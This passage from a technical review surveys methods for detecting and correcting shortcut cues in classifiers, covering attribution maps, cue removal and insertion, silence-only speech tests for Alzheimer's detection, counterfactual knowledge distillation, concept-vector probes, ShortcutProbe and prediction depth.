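### Cues that nobody suspects

In these cases the cue was a piece of text or a person, which is easy to spot on a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class, then trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They called a model "spurious" if adding the cue to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and "normal" if it changed fewer than 10%.

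With both kinds of model at hand, they could compare explanations in three ways:

- On images with the cue, does the spurious model's explanation pick out the cue?
- On images without it, does the spurious model's explanation differ from the normal model's?
- On images with the cue, does the normal model's explanation look as if it used the cue too?

The researchers ran these comparisons for four kinds of attribution map, a method that tests whether a model is sensitive to a concept the user names, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Attribution maps and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what the cue was. Both did worse with the blurred background. On images without the cue, no method reliably distinguished models that used the cue from models that did not. Attribution maps also tended to highlight the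 cue for models that did not use it.

The second comparison is partly a result of how the test works. A model may use the tag when it is present and behave normally otherwise, so its explanations for untagged images should look normal. An analyst needs to see tagged images to notice the problem, but a random sample may not include any. If 1% of the images carry a tag, someone who inspects 50 maps at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one from a tagged image.

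Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and the researchers told one group about possible cues. No explanation helped participants who had not been told about the cues. Among those who had been told, only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues. This is the most direct evidence on how people use these tools, although study participants may look less carefully than engineers responsible for a real system.

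*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective. Kauffmann and colleagues also say that BiLRP can help a person identify a cue they didn't already know about. Their examples support this for conspicuous cues, but earlier work had already reported the garbage-truck logo, and a list of the cues that experts found doesn't show how many they missed.

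The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues themselves recommend attribution maps for confirming a suspected cue, provided that the user makes the maps for images that contain the cue and for the class that goes with it. Nobody has shown that the maps reliably reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect.

### Removing or inserting the cue

Once there is a suspect, it is possible to test reliance without interpreting a map. One edits the cue and runs the model again. The change in the output is

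effect of the cue = f(x) − f(x without the cue)

and, as with swapped backgrounds on Squares, the image is cue-reliant if the predicted label changes. The score that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models works in the opposite direction, by inserting the cue:

insertion score = P(prediction becomes j after adding the cue | prediction was not j before)

where j is the class that goes with the cue. The two directions can give different answers. A model may need the watermark to recognise a badly lit horse without ever mistaking a watermarked cat for one.

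The truck experiment gives a rough insertion score for CLIP. Of the 400 test pictures, 50 showed garbage trucks. With the logo added, 55.1% of the model's errors were other vehicles labelled "garbage truck", or roughly 40 of the 350 pictures of other vehicles. The insertion score is therefore at most about 12%. Adebayo and colleagues counted models below 10% as normal and left out those between 10% and 85%, so their results describe clear-cut cases, while this real one falls near the bottom of the range they excluded.

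Kauffmann and colleagues also removed the cue inside the network by deleting the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy was then 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with the logo, which confirms that the logo had caused the drop. Deleting 20 feature maps reduced both figures to 81.2%, presumably because the model also lost useful information.

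A cue that has no specific location in the image can also be removed. One of their anomaly detectors compared product photographs pixel by pixel, and an analysis by frequency showed that it relied partly on very fine detail all over the image. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures had become better. The defects were still detectable after the smoothing. When the researchers put a blur in front of the detector from the start, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.94 on the old images and 0.93 on the new ones.

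Changing the resizing method is a realistic edit, since a company might easily do it, but many edits are unrealistic. If someone hides a watermark under a black rectangle, the prediction may change because the rectangle itself is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues' half-restored images are hard to trust for the same reason. A useful control is to put the same rectangle elsewhere in the picture and count only the changes that occur more often when it covers the watermark.

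### Giving the model only the cue

The reverse test keeps the cue and removes everything else. It works well for speech recordings, which contain pauses. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, applied it to the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. They extracted the silent parts of each recording, joined them, and trained the speech model wav2vec 2.0 to recognise the disease from the silence alone. They did the same with Mandarin recordings and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, two datasets made from Pitt recordings after noise removal.

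| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |

The silence in the original Pitt recordings was slightly more informative than the full recordings. The likely cause is background noise that differed between patients and healthy participants. After noise removal, the accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%, which is probably no better than chance. The researchers used one recording per person, from 168 patients and 99 healthy participants, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time if the final sample kept these proportions.

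Liu and colleagues trained a new model on the silence, and its success shows that the cue is available in the data, but not that a model trained on full recordings uses it. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, they trained a model only on the participants' speech and then gave it only the interviewer's speech from the same sessions. It still identified the participants with Alzheimer's in the Pitt corpus with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 98.1% on the participants' own speech. An interviewer might talk differently to a patient, but this could also happen in the Mandarin recordings, where the accuracy was only 64.1%. So the Pitt model had very likely learned something about the recordings themselves.

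Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, checked five other corpora for the same problem. They trained separate classifiers on the first second of each recording, its silent parts and the whole recording. The table gives weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0 features.

| Corpus | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silence | Full recording | Silence, noise removed |
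|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | place of recording | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

In three of the five corpora, silence scored as well as the full recording or better. Silence was nearly useless here on MDVR-KCL, but with another set of features and after noise removal, it scored 0.87 on that corpus, compared with 0.73 for the full recording. Such swings are not surprising in a corpus of 37 speakers, with about seven in the test set. TORGO has 15 speakers, so its test set would contain about three.

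Some of the other scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed, so always predicting "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The scores of 0.74, for both the full recordings and the silence, are only a little higher. In UCLASS everyone stutters, so the classifier predicted where the recording took place. Its success shows that the place can be detected from the silence, so it could be a cue in any study that records patients and controls in different rooms. The first second of each recording is a fair cue-only test in TORGO, where it contains no speech in 85% of recordings, but not in Neurovoz, where only 10% of recordings start with a second without speech.

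Finding the exact cue is harder than showing that there is one. The most important features for TORGO were related to loudness, so Jouaiti and Ma adjusted all the recordings to the same average loudness. Classification from silence with those features then scored 0.92, slightly more than before. They say their results do not identify the cues or show that all of the reported performance comes from such cues.

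Both speech studies report averages over many recordings. To score a single recording, one would give the model in use only the silence and check whether its answer is the same as on the full recording.

### Counterfactuals

Removal and cue-only tests require someone to name the cue first, but counterfactuals don't. A counterfactual is a minimally edited version of an image that changes the model's prediction. A program searches for it, and a person then compares the two images and judges whether the core feature has changed. For a model that detects smiles, a counterfactual is true if it turns the smile into a neutral face, and false if the face still smiles and only the watermark is fainter.

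Bender and colleagues use this judgement in a correction method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). For each training image, the program generates a counterfactual, and a "teacher" decides whether it is true or false. The program adds false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels. The smiling face with the faint watermark, for instance, becomes another example of "smiling", which weakens the link between watermark and label. The model then retrains on the enlarged dataset. The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

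To choose the best version of the model, they compute the feedback accuracy on validation images:

feedback accuracy = (counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true) / (all counterfactuals)

The share of false counterfactuals, 1 − feedback accuracy, is close to a direct estimate of reliance. Each false counterfactual shows that the prediction for one image changes while the core feature stays the same, which is nearly the definition of a cue-reliant image. If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 counterfactuals, the feedback accuracy is 15%, and the model appears to rely on something other than the core feature for 85% of the images. An attribution share of 85% would not mean this, because it describes how the scores are spread over one image, not how many predictions would change. Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy only to choose between versions of a model, and they report group accuracies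 in their results tables.

Poor edits can bias the estimate in either direction. Some programs make changes too slight for anyone to see, because networks often react to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. These edits change neither the core feature nor the cue, but the teacher calls the counterfactual false because the core feature is the same, so reliance on the cue looks greater than it is. Other programs change the core feature and the cue together, turning a typical member of one majority group into a typical member of the other. A teacher would accept that counterfactual as true even if the change of cue had caused the new prediction, so reliance would look smaller than it is.

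The definition of a "minimal" edit also matters. If the program counts changed pixels, altering a small watermark is a small edit and altering a whole background is a large one. Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with four programs for generating counterfactuals, and the table shows the resulting accuracy, averaged over the four groups.

| Dataset | Original model | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
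| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE, which keeps the number of changed pixels low, did as well as SCE when the cue was a small watermark, but achieved nothing when the cue was the background or a colour cast over the whole image. This may be because ACE could not find large edits, though the programs differ in other ways too. A low share of false counterfactuals may therefore only mean that the program was unable to change the cue.

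The counterfactuals made with SCE seem to contain real information about the shortcut. On Follicles, SCE changed the size of the follicle before the correction and the cells inside it afterward. Mean group accuracy there rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. On Squares, the model's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher gave random answers, so the gain did not come just from having more images. CFKD did better than the other methods on four of the five datasets, even though those methods had the true group labels. On Camelyon17 it scored 78.7%, below RR-ClArC's 81.3%. However, the network that served as CFKD's teacher was also a form of privileged information, and few users would have one. Delzer and Bender later found CFKD the most consistently effective method in their comparison, but both also co-wrote the CFKD paper, so this is not an independent confirmation.

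Even good edits leave two gaps. A true counterfactual shows one way to change the prediction, but changing only the cue might also have worked, so it is worth swapping the cue in those images too if it has been identified by then. The program may also fail to find any counterfactual for some images. Suppose it succeeds for 150 of 200 images and 120 of the results are false. False counterfactuals then make up 80% of the successes, but their share for all 200 images could be anywhere from 60% to 85%, depending on the 50 images that Bender and colleagues' formula doesn't cover.

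## Probing inner layers for the cue

Once someone has found a few examples that carry a cue, they can look for the rest by running a probe on the network's hidden layers. This takes less work than removing the cue or searching for a counterfactual in every image. The network already computes hidden-layer activations for each input, so the probe adds little computation. It also works for cues that have no location, such as a colour cast.

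### Training a linear probe

Let a(x) be the list of activations that one layer produces for the input x. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results and a constant b. It predicts that the input carries the cue if

w · a(x) + b > 0

Training adjusts w and b on examples with known cue values, while the network stays fixed. In an image network, each channel of a layer produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the picture. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, keep only the largest number in each grid, so the probe gets one number per channel and the cue's position matters little.

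The cue-carrying and cue-free examples should come from the same class. Suppose a probe is trained on the 800 Squares training images to tell bright backgrounds from dark ones. Since 98% of the bright backgrounds have a dark square on them, and 98% of the dark backgrounds have a bright one, a probe that detected only the square's brightness would be 98% accurate without any information about the background. If all the examples have dark squares, the probe cannot use the square's brightness to tell the backgrounds apart. Pahde and colleagues likewise analyse melanoma images separately when they cluster explanations, because the clusters might otherwise correspond to diagnoses.

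Staying within one class leaves few examples with one of the cue's values. Squares has 392 dark squares on bright backgrounds in training but only 8 on dark backgrounds. A probe that always answered "bright" would again be 98% accurate, so one has to balance the two sets or report the accuracy on each. One also has to test the probe on new examples, because accuracy on its own training examples does little to show whether it has found the cue. A layer may have hundreds of channels, and with more channels than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even with randomly assigned cue values.

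### Two ways to get a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for the cue. The traditional choice is the probe's weight vector w, usually from a support vector machine (SVM). If t is +1 for cue-carrying examples and −1 for the others, an SVM chooses w and b to minimise

average of max(0, 1 − t(w · a(x) + b)) + λ‖w‖

The first part penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weights small, and λ sets the balance between the two.

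The alternative is the covariance pattern, which Pahde and colleagues call a Pattern-CAV. With q = 1 for cue-carrying examples and q = 0 for the others, it is

h = cov(a, q) / var(q)

For a cue that is either present or absent, this equals the average activations of examples with the cue minus those of examples without it.

The two vectors can point in quite different directions. In a layer with two units, for example, unit 1 might respond to both a watermark and the picture's brightness, while unit 2 responds only to brightness. Brightness is noise here because it varies independently of the watermark.

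| Picture | Watermark (q) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dim, no watermark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bright, no watermark | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| dim, watermark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bright, watermark | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The best way to classify these pictures is to subtract unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the brightness. An SVM with a small λ therefore finds weights in the direction (1, −1). But adding a watermark raises unit 1 by one and doesn't change unit 2, so the direction that represents the watermark is (1, 0). The variation in brightness has tilted the weight vector 45 degrees away from that direction. The covariance pattern still has the direction (1, 0), because the watermarked pictures average (3, 2) and the others average (2, 2).

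The last two columns show the projections of the activations onto the two vectors. The tilted vector separates the watermarked pictures from the others perfectly, while the pattern ranks a bright picture without a watermark above a dim picture with one. Pahde and colleagues accordingly use SVM weights to find images that contain the cue, and recommend the pattern for representing the cue's direction, for example when correcting the model.

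The pattern is immune only to noise that is unrelated to the cue in the examples at hand. Without the dim watermarked picture, the pattern would be (5, 4) − (2, 2) = (3, 2), which includes a good deal of brightness. When only a handful of examples carry the cue, noise can easily be related to it by chance.

### Ranking every image by its score

A concept vector gives each image a score, the projection

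s(x) = h · a(x)

and sorting a dataset by this score puts the likely cue-carrying images first. Pahde and colleagues use this in a loop that starts from a few cue-carrying examples, which might come from a SpRAy cluster:

1. Fit a concept vector to the current labels.
2. Score all the images currently labelled cue-free.
3. Have a person inspect the highest-scoring ones and correct their labels.
4. Fit the vector again and repeat until the labels stop changing.

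The person looks only at the top of the list, which saves most of the labelling work. But the loop as described checks only images labelled cue-free, so it finds missed examples but leaves in any images in the starting set that were wrongly labelled as having the cue. The results also depend on how varied the starting set is. If all the first examples show a blue band-aid, skin-coloured ones might never reach the top of the list.

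The researchers tested the ranking on three medical image datasets with six cues, three that occurred naturally and three that they inserted into some images of one class.

| Dataset | Cue | Origin | Class that it goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | band-aid | natural | common moles |
| ISIC2019 | ruler | natural | malignant lesions |
| ISIC2019 | black circle, as from a microscope | inserted into 20% of the class | melanoma |
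| HyperKvasir (digestive tract) | timestamp | inserted into 10% | disease |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | pacemaker | natural | enlarged heart |
| CheXpert | raised brightness | inserted into 10% | enlarged heart |

They fitted SVM concept vectors at several layers of VGG16 and ResNet50 and used them to rank held-out test images. For comparison, they ranked the same images by the single channel that did best on validation data. The concept vectors generally did better than the single channels, which makes sense if the networks spread a cue over many channels or use one channel for several things.

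Pahde and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the layer and the cue. For pacemakers, vectors from layers near the output worked, but those from earlier layers failed. The best vector for pacemakers came from the tenth of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, and the best for rulers from the third of ResNet50's four main blocks. As with SpRAy, there is no rule for choosing the layer in advance, so an analyst needs some labelled examples to compare layers. These should be different from the ones used to fit the vectors.

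Pahde and colleagues measured the rankings by the area under the ROC curve and by average precision. The area is computed as for the anomaly detectors, with cue-carrying images in place of anomalous ones. Average precision is the share of cue-carrying images among all images ranked at least as high as a given cue-carrying image, averaged over all cue-carrying images. For a rare cue, average precision is much stricter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images carry a cue, and each of them outranks 99% of the 9,900 others. The area is then 0.99, but the first 99 images on the list could all be cue-free, which would make the average precision only about 0.31. Average precision is therefore the more useful measure for someone who plans to inspect the top of the list.

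The human annotators also missed some rulers and pacemakers. Among the images not labelled as containing either, those with scores around the 99th percentile did contain one. A test against the original labels would count these images as ranking errors, so the measured precision for the natural cues is probably somewhat too low.

The same vector can show where in an image the cue is. LRP normally passes back the output score for a class, but it can pass back s(x) instead, starting from each channel's contribution to the projection. For the microscope circle, the resulting maps highlighted mainly the edge of the black area, though the researchers had marked the whole area as the cue. The best layer for locating a cue was not always the best for retrieving images that contained it.

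A high score is still not a flag. That requires a cut-off, which depends on the model and the dataset.

### A layer can contain a cue that the model ignores

A probe can succeed by reading information that later layers discard, so its success doesn't show that the network uses that information. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* using networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Two kinds of image can have perfectly separable activations in one layer, but if the next layer's weights are all zero, or its units all receive negative inputs, both kinds produce the same output.

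They also tested this on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They coloured each picture in one of ten colours and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the type of clothing, from not at all to perfectly. At each of six correlation levels, they trained five networks to recognise the clothes. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour from the activations entering the last two layers.

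The probes could read the colour at every level, even when it was random and of no use for recognising clothes. A probe's accuracy thus couldn't distinguish networks with a reason to use the colour from networks without one. (Unlike most papers on shortcuts, Walker and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if the network represents it without using it.)

A second set of probes used gradients instead of activations. For each picture, the researchers calculated how the sum of the network's outputs would change with each activation, and called the resulting vector a centroid. Probes trained on centroids could predict the colour only to the extent that it correlated with the type of clothing, as would be expected if the networks used colour only when it helped. However, the comparison assumes that networks trained with random colours ignore them. Recolouring the pictures and checking whether the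 predictions changed would have tested this directly.

Gradients also provide the standard test of whether a model uses a particular concept vector:

sensitivity(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · h

Here f is the part of the network between the probed layer and the output for one class, and its gradient ∇f gives the change in that output for a small change in each activation. The product is the change in the output for a small step in the direction of the cue. RR-ClArC, the correction method that Delzer and Bender tested with SpRAy labels, adds the square of this product to the training error.

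The test depends on using the right vector. In the two-unit example, suppose the rest of the model uses only unit 2, so the watermark has no effect on its output. The gradient is then (0, 1). Its dot product with the covariance pattern (1, 0) is 0, which is correct. The SVM weights (1, −1) were better for finding watermarked pictures, but their dot product with the gradient is −1, which wrongly suggests that watermarks count against the class.

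Analysts often summarise results across many images with the TCAV score, the share of images with a positive sensitivity. TCAV is the concept method that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Pahde and colleagues report the score's distance from 0.5, reasoning that a direction the model doesn't use should raise the output about as often as it lowers it. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a cue that slightly raises the output for every image gets the maximum score. A cue that strongly raises the output for half of the images and strongly lowers it for the rest gets a distance of zero.

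A gradient also describes only a small step, while a real watermark may move the activations a long way. Inserting the cue is more direct where possible. When Pahde and colleagues added the microscope circle to every test image, the accuracy of their ResNet50 fell from 87% to 28%, and the share of other lesions that the model mistook for melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

### Probes can take shortcuts too

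A probe is itself a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can also learn a shortcut. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, a study of models that answer questions about images. These models divide an image into small patches and compute activations for each one. The researchers generated simple diagrams of coloured, lettered nodes joined by arrows, then trained probes to predict, for example, the colour of node A from the activations for a single patch.

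In pilot experiments, some of these probes reached 100% accuracy on patches that contained a coloured node, but they detected only the colour of the patch, not whether the node was A. Because each lettered node stayed in the same place across the test diagrams, a probe applied to the patch at A's position could get every answer right without any information about which node was A.

As a control, Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of training diagrams that had no node A, labelled "absent". A probe that reads only the local colour gets these wrong, so the probe has to use information about whether node A is there. They report that this solved the problem. In a further check, they moved node A to the other side of the test diagrams, and the patches from which its colour could be read moved with it.

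A search for cues needs similar controls. For example, if a probe is meant to detect a hospital's tag in X-rays, the cue-free set should include images with other writing in the same corner. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect any bright text, and its ranking will mix images that have the tag with images that have harmless labels.

The study also gives two examples of information that is present in a model's activations but not used in its answers. In one, the main model, Qwen3-VL 8B, identified the direction of an arrow correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, yet probes could read the direction from its activations. This gap is suggestive, but the researchers counted any probe accuracy above chance as success and tested many layers and positions, so some of the probes' successes could be luck.

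In the other example, Yoshida and colleagues took the image patches from which a probe could read the shape of node A and replaced their activations with an average over the whole test set. Near the end of the part of the model that processes the image, this lowered accuracy on questions about shape by 55.7 points more than replacing the same number of random patches did. Near the end of the part that produces the answer, the difference was zero, although probes could still read the shape from the image patches there. The model had presumably copied what it needed to other positions by then. An analyst who probed only the late layer would have found a clear signal that no longer affected the answer.

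### Searching for shortcut directions without group labels

All of these methods require examples of a known cue. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, try to find the directions without them. They assume that if a model labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two images probably share something other than the bird. The method needs a trained model and a "probe set" of images with class labels, but no group labels.

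For each class, the method collects the images that the model correctly assigns to it and those that it wrongly assigns to it. It then looks for a small number K of directions in the activations v that enter the model's last layer. Let Pv be the projection of v on the space that these directions span, which keeps only the part of v that they can express. The search minimises

loss(last layer applied to Pv, predicted class) + η‖Pv − v‖²

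The first term is small if the projected part alone is enough to produce the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. The second term keeps the projection close to the original activations, and η sets its weight.

The method then retrains the last layer to reduce

λ × (loss on the full activations) / (loss on the projected activations)

where both losses now use the true classes. The ratio falls when the model classifies whole images well and when it does badly from the projected part alone, so the retraining discourages reliance on the directions that the search found.

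Zheng and colleagues' search, like Garg and colleagues' method, depends on the model's mistakes. These are rare on memorised training images, so Zheng and colleagues use held-out images. On Waterbirds, a probe set made from training images brought hardly any improvement, so they used half of the validation images instead. They split each class into a high-loss half and a low-loss half, which stand in for wrong and right predictions even if the model makes no errors. From each half they kept the images on which the model was most confident, which left only about 180 images for Waterbirds.

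The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The third column gives the best result from three earlier correction methods, which also used no group labels. MultiNLI (called MNLI above) and CivilComments are text datasets. The cues are negation words in MultiNLI and references to identity groups in CivilComments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | ShortcutProbe | Change in average accuracy |
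|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 | +1.7 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 77.8 | 83.4 | −3.8 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 | −11.8 |
| MultiNLI | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | +0.4 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 76.6 | 79.9 | −3.7 |

The last column compares ShortcutProbe with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, ShortcutProbe's lead over the best earlier method is well within the variation between runs. The held-out images there are also unusually helpful, because minority groups make up about 5% of the training images but half of the validation images. The probe set therefore probably contains many examples that contradict the shortcut. In CelebA, blond men make up just under 1% of both sets, so the 37.8-point gain there is better evidence for what the method could do with ordinary held-out data.

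It is less certain whether the directions represent the cues. Zheng and colleagues looked at the five images that best matched each learned direction. With K = 2, the two directions matched land and water backgrounds on Waterbirds, and men and women on CelebA. On CheXpert, where the cue is one of six combinations of race and gender, K = 6 worked best.

But the objective doesn't exclude core features. If the K directions include the last layer's weights for each class, the projection reproduces every prediction exactly, including those based on the bird. The individual directions are also somewhat arbitrary, because the objective depends only on the space they span, and two different mixtures of "land" and "water" would span the same space as "land" and "water" themselves. Random directions also improved worst-group accuracy on CheXpert compared with retraining without the shortcut term, so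 part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the cue. To find affected examples with these directions, someone would still have to rank images by their projections and check the top of each list, as with any other concept vector.

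## Reading the label from early layers

The probes described so far predict the cue, so someone has to know what the cue is. A probe that predicts the label needs only the dataset's labels, and its mistakes can still provide information about the cue. Suppose a network recognises a water background more easily than it recognises a bird. Its early layers then represent the background well and the bird poorly, so a probe on one of them will tend to predict "waterbird" for any picture with water, even if the bird is a landbird. Later layers, which represent the bird better, can correct this mistake.

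### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed a way to measure how much of a network an example needs. At each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose activations are closest to those of the example x, and take the most common class among them as that layer's prediction, fₗ(x). If ŷ(x) is the network's final prediction, then

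prediction depth of x = the smallest l for which fⱼ(x) = ŷ(x) at every layer j ≥ l

For example, suppose a six-layer network correctly labels a picture of a waterbird over land, and its nearest neighbours are as follows.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds among the 30 neighbours | 6 | 17 | 11 | 19 | 26 | 30 |
| Prediction | landbird | waterbird | landbird | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |

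The prediction depth is 4. Layer 2 gives the final answer, but layer 3 gives a different one, so layer 2 does not count. The calculation does not use the true label. If the network had called the bird a landbird and all six layers had agreed, the depth would have been 1, even though the answer would have been wrong.

Baldock and colleagues found that networks tend to learn low-depth examples earlier in training. Networks also get these examples right more often, and their answers vary less from one training run to the next.

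### Harmful and benign cues

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, were the first to use prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They start from the observation that a model may ignore a cue that is harder to learn than the core feature. They call a cue s harmful for a model M if

Ψ_M(X, y) < Ψ_M(X, y | do(s))

Here Ψ is the difficulty of predicting the label y from the input X, which one can measure by the mean prediction depth, and do(s) means intervening on the cue so that it no longer goes with the label. A cue is harmful if breaking its link with the label makes the task harder for the model, and benign otherwise.

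The researchers tested this with "dominoes", images made by stacking two small pictures. The lower picture contains the core feature and the upper one contains the cue, and in the training data each perfectly predicts the label. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the upper picture and measured the model's accuracy using only the lower one. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths.

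| Cue (upper picture) | Core feature (lower picture) | Validation accuracy | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | FashionMNIST clothes (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | FashionMNIST clothes (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | KMNIST characters (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | KMNIST characters (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
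| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.50% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

With two classes, an accuracy near 50% means the model had learned almost nothing about the core feature. The unnaturalness of blanking half of an image cannot explain these failures, because the same edit barely lowered accuracy when the cue was the harder picture.

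The last row is less clear-cut. The core-only accuracy varied widely over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues explain that the two depths are close, so the random starting weights influence which feature the model learns. A comparison of depths can thus predict the outcome when the gap is wide, but not when it is about one layer. (The depths also seem to come from a different network, VGG16, which matters for a definition that depends on the model.)

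Murali and colleagues illustrate that dependence with a white patch in the left corner of images of even digits and in the right corner of images of odd digits. An ordinary fully connected network learns the patch's position. A Deep Sets network cannot use the position, because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to where they were. The dataset also matters, because the effect of a cue depends on whether it is easier than the core feature it accompanies.

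### Early peaks in chest X-rays

To look for harmful cues in a whole dataset, Murali and colleagues plot how many images have each prediction depth. They did this for DenseNet-121 networks trained on three collections of chest X-rays. In the first, the COVID-19 images came from GitHub and the negative ones from a hospital dataset. In the second, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one source and 90% of the healthy ones from another. The plots for these two collections had a very high peak in the first four layers, which is suspicious because these diagnoses are hard even for people. Attribution maps for layer 4 also highlighted areas outside the lungs.

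The third collection, from the NIH, is a more realistic test because all its images have the same source. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray and can therefore serve as a cue. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 barely changed during the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. In the other datasets with cues, the early peak was visible by the second epoch.

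For many images, a partly trained network does not yet clearly favour one label. Murali and colleagues therefore leave the depth undefined if an image's neighbours are close to evenly split between labels in any of the last three layers.

The finished NIH model detected pneumothorax with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 when the patients had a drain and 0.74 when they had none, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. We would expect this gap from a model that relies on drains, but the lungs of patients with drains may also look different from those of patients without them. The drain labels are predictions from a second network trained on another hospital's radiology reports.

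An early peak alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. MNIST digits had a mean depth of 2.2 with no planted cue because they are easy to classify, so Murali and colleagues recommend suspecting a shortcut mainly when the task is difficult. They also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs where cows mostly stood on grass and birds were mostly on water. Its depths peaked at layer 1, and it scored 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed. When they balanced the backgrounds in the training data as a control, the depths moved to later layers and the score rose to 80.2%. However, running this control requires already knowing the cue.

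### Errors in early layers

Prediction depth measures how early in the network its final answer appears. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) check instead whether the early answer is wrong. They trained one ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA, each for one epoch, then trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict the label. The classifiers on early layers got nearly all of the minority images wrong, while those on the final layer got a much smaller share wrong.

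The minority errors also tended to be more confident. Tiwari and colleagues measure this by the confidence margin,

cm = (probability of the most likely class) − (probability of the second most likely class)

so a classifier that gives "landbird" 95% and "waterbird" 5% has a margin of 0.90. The average margin was higher for errors on minority images than for other errors, and the difference was largest in early layers.

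Using the errors to flag examples works much better for finding minority examples than for excluding the rest, with a precision of only about 10–20%. The two minority groups in Waterbirds have 240 of the 4,795 training images. If the same precision holds for them, an early readout that catches nearly all 240 would flag about 1,200 to 2,400 images.

Tiwari and colleagues use the readouts in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to copy a larger "teacher". Each training image gets the weight

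weight = 1 if the early readout is right, and exp(β × cm^α) if it is wrong

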